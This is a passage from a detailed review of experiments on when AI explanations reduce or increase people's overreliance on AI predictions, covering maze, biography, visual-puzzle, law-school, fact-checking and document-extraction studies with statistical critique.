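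| Average value after subtracting effort | Small maze | Large maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | 16 | 16 |
| Solve alone | 18 | 10 |
| Trace the highlighted path | 18.6 | 17 |
| Follow the written directions | 16.6 | 10 |

In a small maze, people do best by solving it or tracing the path. They catch the AI's mistakes with or without an explanation, so the explanation doesn't affect overreliance. In a large maze with no explanation, or with written directions, they do best by accepting every AI suggestion, including the mistakes. A highlighted path makes checking slightly better than accepting, so overreliance disappears. If a right answer is worth 60 points instead of 20, accepting earns 48 and solving a large maze earns 50, so people should stop copying the AI even without an explanation. The observed changes are gradual because real people differ in how much they mind effort.

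More generally, let V be the value of a right answer, S the cost of solving the task, C the cost of checking the explanation and p the AI's accuracy. Checking beats accepting when

C < (1 − p) × (V − S)

In the large maze this limit is 0.2 × (20 − 10) = 2 points. A harder task makes checking slightly less attractive compared with accepting, because anyone who finds a mistake then faces a harder problem. Explanations have more effect in large mazes because people without them give up on solving the maze, while people with a highlighted path can still check it with little effort. The limit also shrinks as the AI improves. At 95% accuracy it falls to half a point, and even tracing the highlighted path is no longer worth the effort. People would then follow all of the AI's mistakes, although there would be fewer of them.

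The example assumes that people know how accurate the AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates agents that have the same three options but must learn how far to trust the AI. They find out for certain whether the AI was right only when they check its answer. When they use an answer without checking, they get a less precise and more favorable impression of the AI's accuracy. People who learn this way could stop checking and so miss the evidence that would make them start again.

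### How well the account holds up

The fifth study, with 76 people, measured how much participants valued an explanation. They chose between solving a maze with only the AI's prediction for 100 credits and solving it with the prediction and an explanation for fewer credits. The lower offer fell each time a participant took it and rose each time they refused, until it settled near the point where they had no preference. In medium mazes, participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more than they gave up for a highlighted path in small mazes. This fits the account, though people might also give up credits for a highlighted path because it makes accepting the AI's answer feel safer, not because they intend to check it.

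Before turning to mazes, the same team tested similar predictions in two preregistered studies with questions about Wikipedia passages. Participants had one paragraph to read in the easy version and five in the hard version, and the explanation highlighted the AI's answer in the text. None of the predicted effects came close to statistical significance, and the researchers stopped both studies early. They suggest that five paragraphs weren't really harder than one, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched for key words.

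That is plausible, but nobody measured the effort of reading and checking beforehand, so the account's failed predictions can always be explained by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to read and check. The maze studies are stronger here because the researchers predicted the effects of written directions and bonuses in advance, and both predictions came true. Casolin and colleagues accept that the account can explain why explanations often fail to improve decisions, but say its limitations prevent it from applying to people's work with AI in general.

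The cost-benefit account also doesn't fully explain the results of Bansal and colleagues. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy for explanations to save any effort, and that the arguments about law-school questions were too complicated. This would explain why explanations didn't reduce overreliance, but not why people followed wrong predictions more often when they saw one. Under the account, people should ignore an explanation that isn't worth checking and behave as they would without it, as people given written directions did in the mazes. Perhaps an argument can sound convincing to someone who hasn't checked it, in a way that a list of turns can't. The account would have to be extended to include that kind of persuasion, for instance by letting an explanation raise people's estimate of the AI's accuracy.

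### Easy and hard biographies

Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) reported what looks like the opposite pattern in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. Explanations reduced overreliance when decisions were easy, but the benefit disappeared as decisions became harder.

Their 200 participants read short biographies taken from the internet and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A simple model made predictions based on which words appeared in the text. Ninety-seven participants also saw feature-based explanations, which highlighted the words that counted most for and against the prediction. Not counting attention checks, everyone judged nine biographies without AI and then 19 with it, and the AI was right on 14 of those 19. As in the maze studies, participants got no feedback and did not know the AI's accuracy.

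Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they judged a biography without AI. If a is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

d = 1 − (a − 0.2) / 0.8

The score is 0 when everyone chooses the same profession and 1 when people split evenly among all five. One of the easiest biographies described a woman who had begun her career at an elementary school and whom the AI called a professor. The table shows how often people gave the AI's wrong answer, as implied by the coefficients of the researchers' models:

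| Difficulty | Without AI | Prediction only | Prediction with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (3 biographies) | 4% | 21% | 13% |
| Medium (8 biographies) | 26% | 48% | 43% |
| Hard (3 biographies) | 51% | 74% | 77% |

In estimates from the same models, error recovery rose from about 78% to 86% on easy biographies when people saw explanations, and from 18% to 20% on hard ones. The researchers had expected explanations to have no effect on easy decisions and to increase overreliance on hard ones.

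The evidence for it is thin. The effect of explanations on agreement with wrong predictions changed significantly with difficulty (p = .039), but when the researchers analyzed easy, medium and hard biographies separately, they found no significant difference between the two AI conditions in any group. The effect on error recovery did not change significantly with difficulty (p = .118). Only three biographies represented easy decisions, and the statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not for chance differences between biographies, so another three could well give a different result.

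The hard biographies also make overreliance difficult to measure. One described a woman with a psychology degree who had been a professor of public policy at Harvard for ten years. The dataset labels her a psychologist, so anyone who agreed with the AI that she was a professor counted as overrelying on it. About half of the people who judged the hard biographies without AI gave the same "wrong" answers. Much of the agreement in the bottom row of the table is therefore not reliance, and some of it is arguably correct.

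### Hard to solve and hard to check

The maze and biography results don't conflict, because "hard" means something different in each, as Zhang and colleagues point out. A large maze is hard because finding the way out takes a lot of effort, but anyone who makes the effort will find a single clear answer. A biography is hard because several professions are plausible, not because it is longer or more complicated than an easy one, and rereading it may not show which profession is right.

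An even more important difference between the explanations is that a person can check a highlighted path knowing only that paths may not cross walls. They don't need to know which exit is right, so the AI's answer can be easy to check even when the maze is very hard to solve. No such rule exists for highlighted words in a biography. Suppose the AI calls a psychologist a professor and highlights "research". A reader who already knows the person's occupation can see that the word misled the AI, but a reader who is unsure learns only that "research" often appears in biographies of professors, which is true and gives no reason to doubt the prediction.

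Distinguishing how hard a task is to solve from how hard an explanation is to check therefore resolves the conflict over hard cases. Highlighted paths helped in large mazes because they were still easy to check. Highlighted words did not help with hard biographies because people could check them only if they already knew the answer. Consistent with this, written directions were hard to check and did not help in large mazes.

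Among the easy cases, highlighted words seemed to help with biographies, while highlighted paths did nothing in small mazes. The most likely reason is that people almost never followed wrong predictions in small mazes to begin with, so the highlights had little to correct. On easy biographies, people followed wrong predictions 21% of the time, though they rarely made the same mistake alone. Some participants may have accepted the AI's answer after only a glance, and a badly chosen highlighted word might have been enough to make them reconsider.

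A companion experiment supports part of this account. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to identify objects in noisy images, first alone and then with an AI's prediction, sometimes with a heat map. They used EEG recordings of brain activity to estimate how much mental effort each image demanded. People were much more likely to adopt wrong predictions on demanding images, and the heat maps made no significant difference on either demanding or undemanding ones. The researchers note that a heat map often covers a sensible part of the image even when the prediction is wrong, so a person who can't identify the object can't use it to find the error. On undemanding images, people rarely adopted wrong predictions anyway. With only 34 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate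 effect.

This reconciliation came after the results, and no experiment here independently varied the difficulty of the task and the difficulty of checking the explanation. The maze studies changed how hard the explanation was to check while keeping the maze the same. In the biography experiment, a harder decision also made the explanation harder to check, so it cannot separate the two. A better test would give people hard biographies with an explanation they could check without knowing the answer, such as a link to an official register of surgeons, and large mazes with one they could not, such as a coloured patch over the area that most influenced the AI. If the distinction is right, only the link should reduce overreliance.

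Few explanations outside puzzles are as easy to check as a highlighted path. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), an article about the maze studies, Vasconcelos says developers have few techniques that make checking an answer much less work than doing the task, and adds, "Maybe we need to build some." The section on why the effect changes with the task discusses verifiability as a general theory.

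### What happened when the AI was right

For their maze studies, Vasconcelos and colleagues report how often people followed wrong predictions but not how often they followed correct ones, even though the predictions were correct in 80% of the mazes. A drop in overreliance could therefore mean that highlighted paths helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, or that they made people more suspicious of every prediction.

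General suspicion of the AI is unlikely to be the full explanation. In an exploratory analysis of large mazes, people with highlighted paths were more accurate overall than people with predictions alone. The AI was wrong in one maze out of five, so if error recovery rose by about 40 points, as much as overreliance fell, this added about 8 points to overall accuracy. A fall of more than 10 points in agreement with correct predictions would have cancelled that gain. Even if agreement had dropped by the full 10 points, say from 90% to 80%, d' would have risen from about 0.8 to 1.5. These rough figures suggest that people probably became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

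It is still unknown whether highlighted paths also helped people accept correct predictions. They should have, because a path that reaches the exit without crossing a wall proves that the AI is right, and someone struggling with a large maze might otherwise have rejected a correct answer. But if people who saw only predictions already accepted nearly all the correct ones, almost the whole benefit came from catching errors. The biography experiment doesn't show whether explanations helped people accept correct predictions either, because Zhang and colleagues included 14 correct predictions only to give participants a realistic impression of the AI and did not analyse the answers. Their EEG experiment measured responses to both correct and incorrect predictions, and the heat maps had no significant effect on how often people switched from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one.

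## Visual puzzles and law-school questions, two results from similar experiments

The maze studies left open how explanations affected people's response to correct predictions. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured responses to correct and incorrect predictions on two kinds of problem. On visual puzzles, people who read a language model's reasons accepted most of its right answers and corrected few of its wrong ones. On law-school questions, people who read a model's reasons did better both when the model was right and when it was wrong.

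### The two kinds of problem

RAVEN is a collection of computer-generated puzzles in the style of a well-known intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of panels with the last one missing, and eight options to fill the gap. In an invented example, the top row shows one, two and three black triangles, the middle row shows one, two and three grey squares, and the bottom row starts with one and two white circles. The right answer is three white circles. Suppose an AI picks three grey circles and explains that each panel in a row has one more shape than the one before, so the last panel must have three. The explanation is true, but it overlooks the rule that all the shapes in a row are the same colour.

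The law-school questions come from the LSAT, the admission test that Bansal and colleagues also used, and each has four options. Here is an invented example: "Every bakery on Mill Street that grinds its own flour has won a prize. Hart's, on Mill Street, has won a prize, so Hart's must grind its own flour. What is wrong with the argument?" The correct answer is that bakeries that buy their flour may also have won prizes. A tempting wrong answer is that the judges may have been biased.

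### Accuracy and confidence after each step

In the first study, 27 master's students worked on up to 16 RAVEN puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose an answer alone, then saw the AI's prediction, and finally saw an explanation. They could revise their answer and their confidence after the prediction and again after the explanation. In one half of the session, the predictions and written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. In the other half, the predictions came from DCNet, a neural network trained on these puzzles, and the explanations were heat maps. The researchers told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time.

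| | Alone | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Mean confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

People answered more accurately after seeing the model's prediction, but their confidence did not rise until they saw the explanation (p = .010). The explanation did not significantly change their accuracy (p = .960). Cohen and colleagues call this gap between persuasion and performance the persuasion paradox.

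The average can stay unchanged if explanations help people when the prediction is right and hurt them when it is wrong, as Bansal and colleagues found. Cohen and colleagues tested for this and detected no difference in the explanation's effect between right and wrong predictions. Their test used only 206 trials, and they advise caution about the null result.

The staged design also makes it hard for an explanation to change anyone's answer. By the time participants saw one, they had already answered twice, the second time after considering the model's prediction. No group reconsidered the puzzle a third time without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from spending more time on it.

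### Comparing groups

The next two studies assigned people to separate groups of 20, each with one form of help. The RAVEN study had 100 participants and the LSAT study had 80. The researchers recruited them all through university mailing lists, and all had a background in science or engineering. Everyone answered ten questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six. The table shows the rates for the main groups, with accuracy calculated as in the section on measurement.

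| | Agreement with correct predictions | Error recovery | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **RAVEN** | | | |
| Written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Displayed probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| **LSAT** | | | |
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Written explanation from ChatGPT | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Displayed probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

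In the groups with displayed probabilities, people saw the probability the model assigned to each option, but no reasons. The RAVEN study also included people who worked alone (24.6% accuracy), saw only predictions (53.5%) or saw heat maps (55.0%).

On RAVEN, people who read written explanations accepted more of the AI's correct predictions than people who saw probabilities, but they corrected fewer than half as many of its errors. At these rates, according to the break-even formula, written explanations would have outperformed probabilities if the AI had been right more than about 72% of the time.

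Measuring the effect of the explanations themselves requires a comparison with the prediction-only group. Cohen and colleagues report that recovery was lowest with written explanations, so people who saw only predictions must have recovered from more than 16.2% of the errors. Since their overall accuracy was 53.5%, they must have agreed with at most about 78% of correct predictions. People who saw written explanations therefore agreed with correct predictions at least 6 percentage points more often and recovered from errors less often, and their overall accuracy was 3.5 points higher. This is the familiar pattern of people following the AI more whether it is right or wrong.

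The probabilities may have helped mainly by suggesting other answers, rather than by raising doubt about the prediction. A RAVEN puzzle has eight options, so someone who rejects the prediction still has to find the right one, and people working alone seldom did. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options, which gave a doubtful participant a second choice to consider, whereas Claude gave reasons only for the option it had picked.

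### An automatic rule that did better

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how accuracy would have changed among people who saw probabilities if DCNet's answer had replaced theirs only when its top option led the next by more than 10 percentage points. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%.

Under the rule, error recovery was 31.2%, compared with 37.5% for the people themselves, while agreement with correct predictions rose from 75.8% to 95.0%. The rule kept 23 correct predictions that people had rejected and discarded five corrections they had made. This result is a benchmark calculated from the same 20 people's answers, and nobody has tested how people would respond to being overruled.

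### More right answers accepted and more wrong ones corrected

On the LSAT, written explanations raised accuracy by 24 points over predictions alone. The accuracy formula separates the two sources of the gain:

0.6 × (89.2 − 62.5) + 0.4 × (47.5 − 27.5) = 16 + 8 = 24 points

Two thirds of the improvement came from people accepting correct predictions more often. People who saw only predictions rejected more than a third of the correct ones, so there was a lot of room for improvement. They scored 48.5%, but would have scored 60% by copying the AI every time.

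A lower acceptance threshold does not easily explain this result, because it would have reduced error recovery. The explanations must have helped people either recognise a wrong answer or find the right one after rejecting it. Recovery counts only cases where someone did both, so we can't tell from the figures which of the two improved.

The expert explanations, which the researchers took from Bansal and colleagues, helped much less. The label "expert" doesn't quite fit the ones that argue for wrong options, because Bansal's team wrote those itself. ChatGPT's texts had a different purpose, since the researchers asked it to describe in a sentence or two what each of the four options said and how it related to the argument.

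Displayed probabilities did not help overall on the LSAT, probably because ChatGPT often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The researchers also got ChatGPT's probabilities by asking it how confident it was, whereas DCNet's came from its internal scores.

### How reliable the numbers are

In the LSAT experiment, the 20 people in each group saw wrong predictions on the same four questions, which gave 80 judgments per group. People with written explanations corrected the error in 38 of the 80 cases, compared with 22 for people with predictions alone. If the judgments were independent, the 95% interval for this 20-point difference would run from about 5 to 35 points. But because they concern only four questions, most of the 16 extra corrections could come from a single question where ChatGPT's explanation happened to reveal the mistake.

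The RAVEN comparison has a more serious problem, because the groups did not necessarily solve the same puzzles. One group saw Claude's predictions with written explanations, another saw DCNet's predictions with probabilities, and the prediction-only group saw five predictions from each model. The researchers did not alter any predictions, so for each condition they had to choose ten puzzles with six correct predictions and four wrong ones. The four errors in one condition may have been easier to correct than those in another.

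In the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues reported a highly significant difference in RAVEN error recovery between the conditions (test statistic 50.55), but in the revised analysis the difference just missed significance (p = .055). The first version gave the same test statistic for accuracy, although two different measures would hardly ever produce identical values. Its test also seems to have counted the automatic rule as a sixth group, even though the rule reused other participants' answers.

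The LSAT results have the same duplication, with a statistic of 22.30 for both recovery and accuracy, even in the latest version. A rough calculation suggests that the figure belongs to accuracy. If individual scores varied about as much as expected by chance, the differences between the four groups would give a statistic of around 25 for accuracy but only around 7 for recovery, just short of significance (p of about .08). The improvement in overall accuracy is therefore well supported within this small experiment. The LSAT result is unusual because of the claim that explanations helped people recover from errors, but that claim has weaker support than the printed p-value (below .001) suggests.

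The August 2026 revision is more careful in other ways. In the first version, Cohen and colleagues wrote that explanations "substantially suppress" recovery on visual puzzles and that displaying probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and recovery. In the revision, they call the probabilities only "descriptively strongest" on RAVEN, and say that neither probabilities nor explanations significantly improved accuracy over the prediction alone. They originally attributed the contrast between the tasks to "cognitive modality", meaning whether people reason in images or in words, but now list this as one of several possible causes and say their experiments cannot isolate any of them.

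On RAVEN, the displayed probabilities had both the highest ratings and the highest accuracy of any form of help people used, and the same was true of ChatGPT's explanations on the LSAT. These results fit poorly with Cohen and colleagues' conclusion in the first version that ratings such as trust and clarity are poor guides to performance. The evidence for the persuasion paradox comes mainly from the staged study, where confidence rose by 0.2 on a five-point scale.

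### Pictures, words and what the explanations covered

The idea behind the contrast between visual and verbal tasks is that people must translate a written explanation of a RAVEN puzzle into shapes and positions, while an LSAT explanation is in the same form as the question. The mazes fit this idea, since a path drawn on the maze helped and written directions did not. The RAVEN heat maps fit it less well, since they were visual explanations for a visual task, yet accuracy was only 1.5 points higher with them than with predictions alone. Matching the format of the task is evidently not enough, because a heat map shows which areas affected the network's answer but not which rule it applied.

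Claude also sometimes miscounted the shapes in the pictures, so for some puzzles the researchers added the correct counts to their request. The RAVEN explanations may have been worse regardless of their form.

The options that the explanations covered seem to me at least as important as the difference between pictures and words. On RAVEN, people read three or four lines in favour of one option, while on the LSAT they read about all four options, which makes the text close to a contrastive explanation. In the bakery example, someone who saw the AI choose the option about biased judges would also read that another option points to prize-winning bakeries that buy their flour. Reading that could show them both that the AI was wrong and which answer was right.

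The LSAT texts may also have helped people understand the questions. The researchers paid participants in Israeli shekels and required sufficient English but did not test it. If many participants were reading difficult arguments in a second language, a short paraphrase of each option would have been useful whether the AI was right or wrong. This would help explain the low accuracy with predictions alone and the improvement in both cases.

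A much larger LSAT experiment found no such benefit. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people in the United States, nearly all native English speakers, ten questions, five of which the AI answered correctly. People who saw only GPT-5's answers got 6.18 right on average, and people who also saw a summary of its reasoning got 6.11. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 2, well below the 24-point gain in the smaller study. Trust in the AI was higher with the summary, at 3.83 compared with 3.61 on a five-point scale.

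These totals combine right and wrong predictions, so a gain on one could have cancelled a loss on the other. They are still evidence against the idea that explanations improve people's answers whenever the task is verbal. A third group read a full reasoning trace and did worse, with 5.46 right. But the trace came from a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and the answer stayed hidden until people pressed a button, so the length of the text may not be the reason.

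Length can matter, though. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), people judged whether a language model's responses were correct. They had an estimated 54% chance of recognizing a wrong response as wrong if it was medium-length, compared with 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. People also did best with medium-length responses when the model was right. The RAVEN and LSAT explanations differed in length as well as in subject and coverage.

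Swapping the formats would help separate these causes. One group could read a sentence about every option in a RAVEN puzzle, and another could read only the case for the AI's choice on an LSAT question, with the same model writing both. If written explanations help because the task is verbal, the LSAT group should still recover from more errors than people who see only predictions. If they help because they cover the alternatives, the benefit should appear in the RAVEN group instead.

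## Fact-checking with the AI's reasons or with the evidence alone

On the law-school questions, the explanations that helped people covered every option, including those the AI had not chosen. In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge claims true or false, and compared explanations for one answer with explanations for both. They also gave some participants only the passages the AI had read, without its prediction or reasons. Fact-checking suits this comparison because people can read the evidence without seeing the AI's conclusion.

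### Claims written to fool people

Si and colleagues drew 200 claims, half of them true, from the FoolMeTwice collection. Crowd workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles and tried to make them hard to judge. A search program found the ten most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each claim. ChatGPT, then running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, used these paragraphs to write a short explanation that included its verdict. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

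The 80 participants, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims. One group had no help. The other four groups saw the retrieved passages, ChatGPT's explanation, both of these, or a contrastive explanation, which contained one argument that the claim was true and one that it was false, with no overall verdict.

| Accuracy of people who saw | When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was right | When it was wrong |
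|---|---|---|
| No help | 61% | 49% |
| Retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Contrastive explanation | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were about equally accurate with explanations (74%) and with passages (73%), compared with 59% without help. Checking a claim took one minute with an explanation and two and a half with passages. But people who read a wrong explanation did worse than chance. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation had looked convincing, or that they knew nothing about the topic and had trusted ChatGPT.

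None of the five groups saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, so the experiment can't show how much of this harm came from the reasons and how much from the verdict.

### Arguments for both answers

The contrastive explanation raised accuracy from 35% to 56% (p = .009) when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% (p = .008) when the ordinary explanation was right. By the break-even formula, ordinary explanations give higher overall accuracy if the AI is right more than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right 78% of the time. At these rates, people with contrastive explanations would have judged about 69% of all claims correctly, fewer than with ordinary ones.

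The pooled rates give a d' of about 0.74 for ordinary explanations and 0.76 for contrastive ones. People who read both arguments were hardly any better at telling whether ChatGPT was right, but they were less likely to end up with its answer in either case. These estimates are rough because each group made only about 70 judgments on claims with a wrong explanation. They match what Bansal and colleagues found in their pilot study, where explaining two answers helped people only when the AI was wrong.

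Arguments for and against a claim can leave a reader unable to decide whether it is true. For example, one claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when it argued against the claim, but when it argued in favour, it repeated that he ranked third and attributed this to Wikipedia. Both arguments sounded equally sure, and a reader without the article couldn't tell which ranking was right.

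In written comments on the contrastive explanations, 42% of responses described choosing the stronger argument, and 27% described noticing that both arguments led to the same answer. The arguments sometimes agreed because ChatGPT declared a claim true when the researchers had asked it to argue that it was false. These errors gave readers a clue, but a more capable model would presumably make fewer of them and argue more smoothly for the wrong side, so the 56% may not hold for current models.

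Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) use "contrastive" more narrowly in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*. For them, a contrastive explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the AI's recommendation and Q is an alternative the person might have expected. Their system recommends a form of exercise, predicts what people would typically have chosen, and explains only the points on which the two choices differ. In an experiment with 628 people, participants who read these explanations later made better decisions on their own than participants who read ordinary ones, and were no less accurate while they had the AI's help.

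Readers of Si and colleagues' version have to choose between two arguments, whereas readers of Buçinca and colleagues' version still get a recommendation and can simply follow it. The improvement in skills is therefore no reason to expect that Buçinca and colleagues' version would protect people from wrong recommendations. The section on bird photographs describes a visual approach, in which people see alternative answers as images.

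### Nine displays of the same fact-check

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of an AI's fact-check people should see. The team, at Google DeepMind, wanted to help people supervise AI systems whose answers are becoming harder to check. They used 1,918 sentences from replies that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The participants, recruited online, could search the web for themselves in every condition.

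The fact-checking AI, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, copied useful quotes, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence score was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict, so a score just above 50% meant the runs were almost evenly split.

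The AI was right on 87.7% of all sentences, and individual participants were right on 75.1%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, while a majority vote among participants reached 71.3%. The researchers focused on these sentences because an assistant that is less accurate than the people it helps could easily lower their accuracy.

They ran ten versions of the experiment with different people in each. In one version participants had no AI help. The other nine used displays built from five components:

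- search results, with links and short extracts from each page;
- evidence, meaning the quotes the AI had selected, which matched the web pages word for word;
- reasoning about each claim, with references to the quotes;
- the verdict;
- the confidence score.

One display had only search results, and another added the evidence. Six more contained different combinations of the reasoning (always with its evidence), the verdict and the confidence score. The ninth, which the researchers called debate, showed two complete fact-checks supporting opposite verdicts.

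Jain and colleagues report the results for right and wrong verdicts mainly as a chart and model coefficients. Most figures in the first two columns below were converted from those coefficients and the overall accuracies, and could be off by several points.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
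| Search results | about 72% | about 63% | 69% |
| Search results and evidence | about 80% | about 63% | 73% |
| Verdict alone | about 80% | about 55% | about 70% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | about 68% |
| Evidence and reasoning, no verdict | about 80% | about 55% | about 70% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | about 88% | about 43% | 70% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 86% | about 46% | about 70% |
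| Debate | about 69% | about 58% | 65% |

People who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict together were the most accurate when the AI was right and the least accurate when it was wrong. When it was wrong, they were significantly less accurate than with no help, whether or not they also saw a confidence score (p < .001 in both cases). The verdict with only a confidence score also lowered accuracy significantly when the AI was wrong, but by less (p = .042). The verdict alone and the reasoning without a verdict seemed to lower accuracy in these cases too, but those drops were not statistically significant.

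One group in this experiment saw only the verdict, so the effect of the explanation can be separated from the effect of the verdict, which was not possible in Si and colleagues' experiment. Adding evidence and reasoning to the verdict raised participants' accuracy by about 8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 12 when it was wrong. These effects cancel out when the AI is right about 60% of the time, which is almost exactly its accuracy on these sentences, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

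Showing people search results and evidence raised their accuracy by about 9 percentage points when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. This was the only display that significantly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. It also seems to have helped people distinguish the AI's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. Sensitivity (d') was about 0.8 without help, 1.0 with the evidence, reasoning and verdict, and 1.2 with the evidence alone, if each answer that matched the AI's verdict counts as an acceptance, even when people couldn't see the verdict.

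Debate made people harder to convince but not more accurate. Their overall accuracy was lower with debate than with any other display, though not significantly lower than with no help. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the researchers suspect that many participants stopped reading.

### How firm the benefit of evidence is

The harm from showing everything is better established than the benefit of showing evidence alone. The improvement in overall accuracy with evidence had a p-value of .023, which would not remain significant after a standard correction for comparing nine displays with the same baseline. When the researchers repeated the comparison with a bonus for accurate work, accuracy was 72.4% with evidence and 68.9% without help, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .35).

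The study detected no harm from showing evidence alone, but the margin of error on the sentences the AI got wrong is wide enough that the evidence could have lowered accuracy by five points or a little more. That is still much less than the drop of about 18 points among people who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict.

The bonus, equal to an hour's pay for anyone at least 80% accurate, had a different effect from the bonus in the maze studies. Among people without AI help, it raised accuracy on the sentences the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But it did not help people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, whose accuracy on those sentences stayed at around 40%. Someone who makes more effort on a large maze can find out whether the AI is right by tracing the path, but a fact-checker who makes the same extra effort may read the AI's reasoning more carefully and still find it convincing.

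### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

Of the 1,918 sentences, Jain and colleagues intended people to check only the 280 on which the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. They used people's majority vote for those and accepted the AI's verdict on the rest. This works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy and people don't find the same sentences hard as the AI does. Both conditions held well enough here. The AI was right on about 92% of the sentences where its verdict was accepted.

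Using unassisted votes for the other 280 sentences raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The votes were right 71.3% of the time, while the AI verdicts they replaced were right 60.5% of the time, so about 30 more of the 1,918 sentences were judged correctly. When the people voting had seen the evidence, overall accuracy reached 91.3%. People and the AI together were thus more accurate than either alone, even though the AI was more accurate than people overall.

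Evidence probably doesn't explain all of the last two points. If the cut-off was still 62%, the votes must have been right on about 85% of the 280 sentences, far above the 73.3% that individuals with evidence achieved. Combining several votes would explain part of this difference. The researchers also acknowledge that practice may have raised the result, because they opened this experiment to everyone who had taken part before. The 89.3% came from the first round of ratings. They also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which tends to make a cut-off look a little better than it would on new ones.

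In a later round, unassisted participants were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%, and on 74.1% of the 280 doubtful ones. Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing participants everything, including the confidence score, now lowered accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = .004). Routing still helped. Overall accuracy was 90.3% with unassisted votes, 90.5% with votes from people who saw evidence, and 88.9% with votes from people who saw everything.

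A likely reason the benefit faded is that practised participants could find and select quotes themselves. The AI's verdict was no more accurate than before, so people who were now right 74% of the time had more to lose by following it. This fits Berger and colleagues' model, in which accepting more advice can hurt people who are more accurate than the AI. Practice may not be the only cause, because the people who chose to come back may have been more skilled than those who didn't.

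### A whole article, three passages or an explanation

Evidence also takes time to check, which matters to anyone reviewing hundreds of AI answers. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, all the displays slowed people down because they had more to read. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, measured speed and error detection in extracting facts from documents, a task that researchers and lawyers increasingly give to AI.

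The 162 participants checked an AI's answers about three news articles on the conservation of threatened animals. For each article, the AI had filled in five fields: where the study took place, what digital technology it used, what threatened the animal, what the researchers found and what they recommended. A third of the participants could open the full article, another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the AI's answer, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model. Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect but did not have to supply the right one, so the experiment measured error detection and not error recovery.

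All 15 of the AI's original answers were right. The researchers therefore had the model, OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-20b, also write plausible wrong answers, so that 30% of the answers participants saw were wrong. The rates below for right and wrong answers are calculated from the overall accuracy and acceptance that Irons and colleagues report.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
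|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
| Wrong answers detected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .08), but error detection did, by a wide margin. People who read explanations were the fastest but missed about three in five wrong answers. People who read passages were slower than that group but faster than people with the full article, and they caught errors at least as well as any other group.

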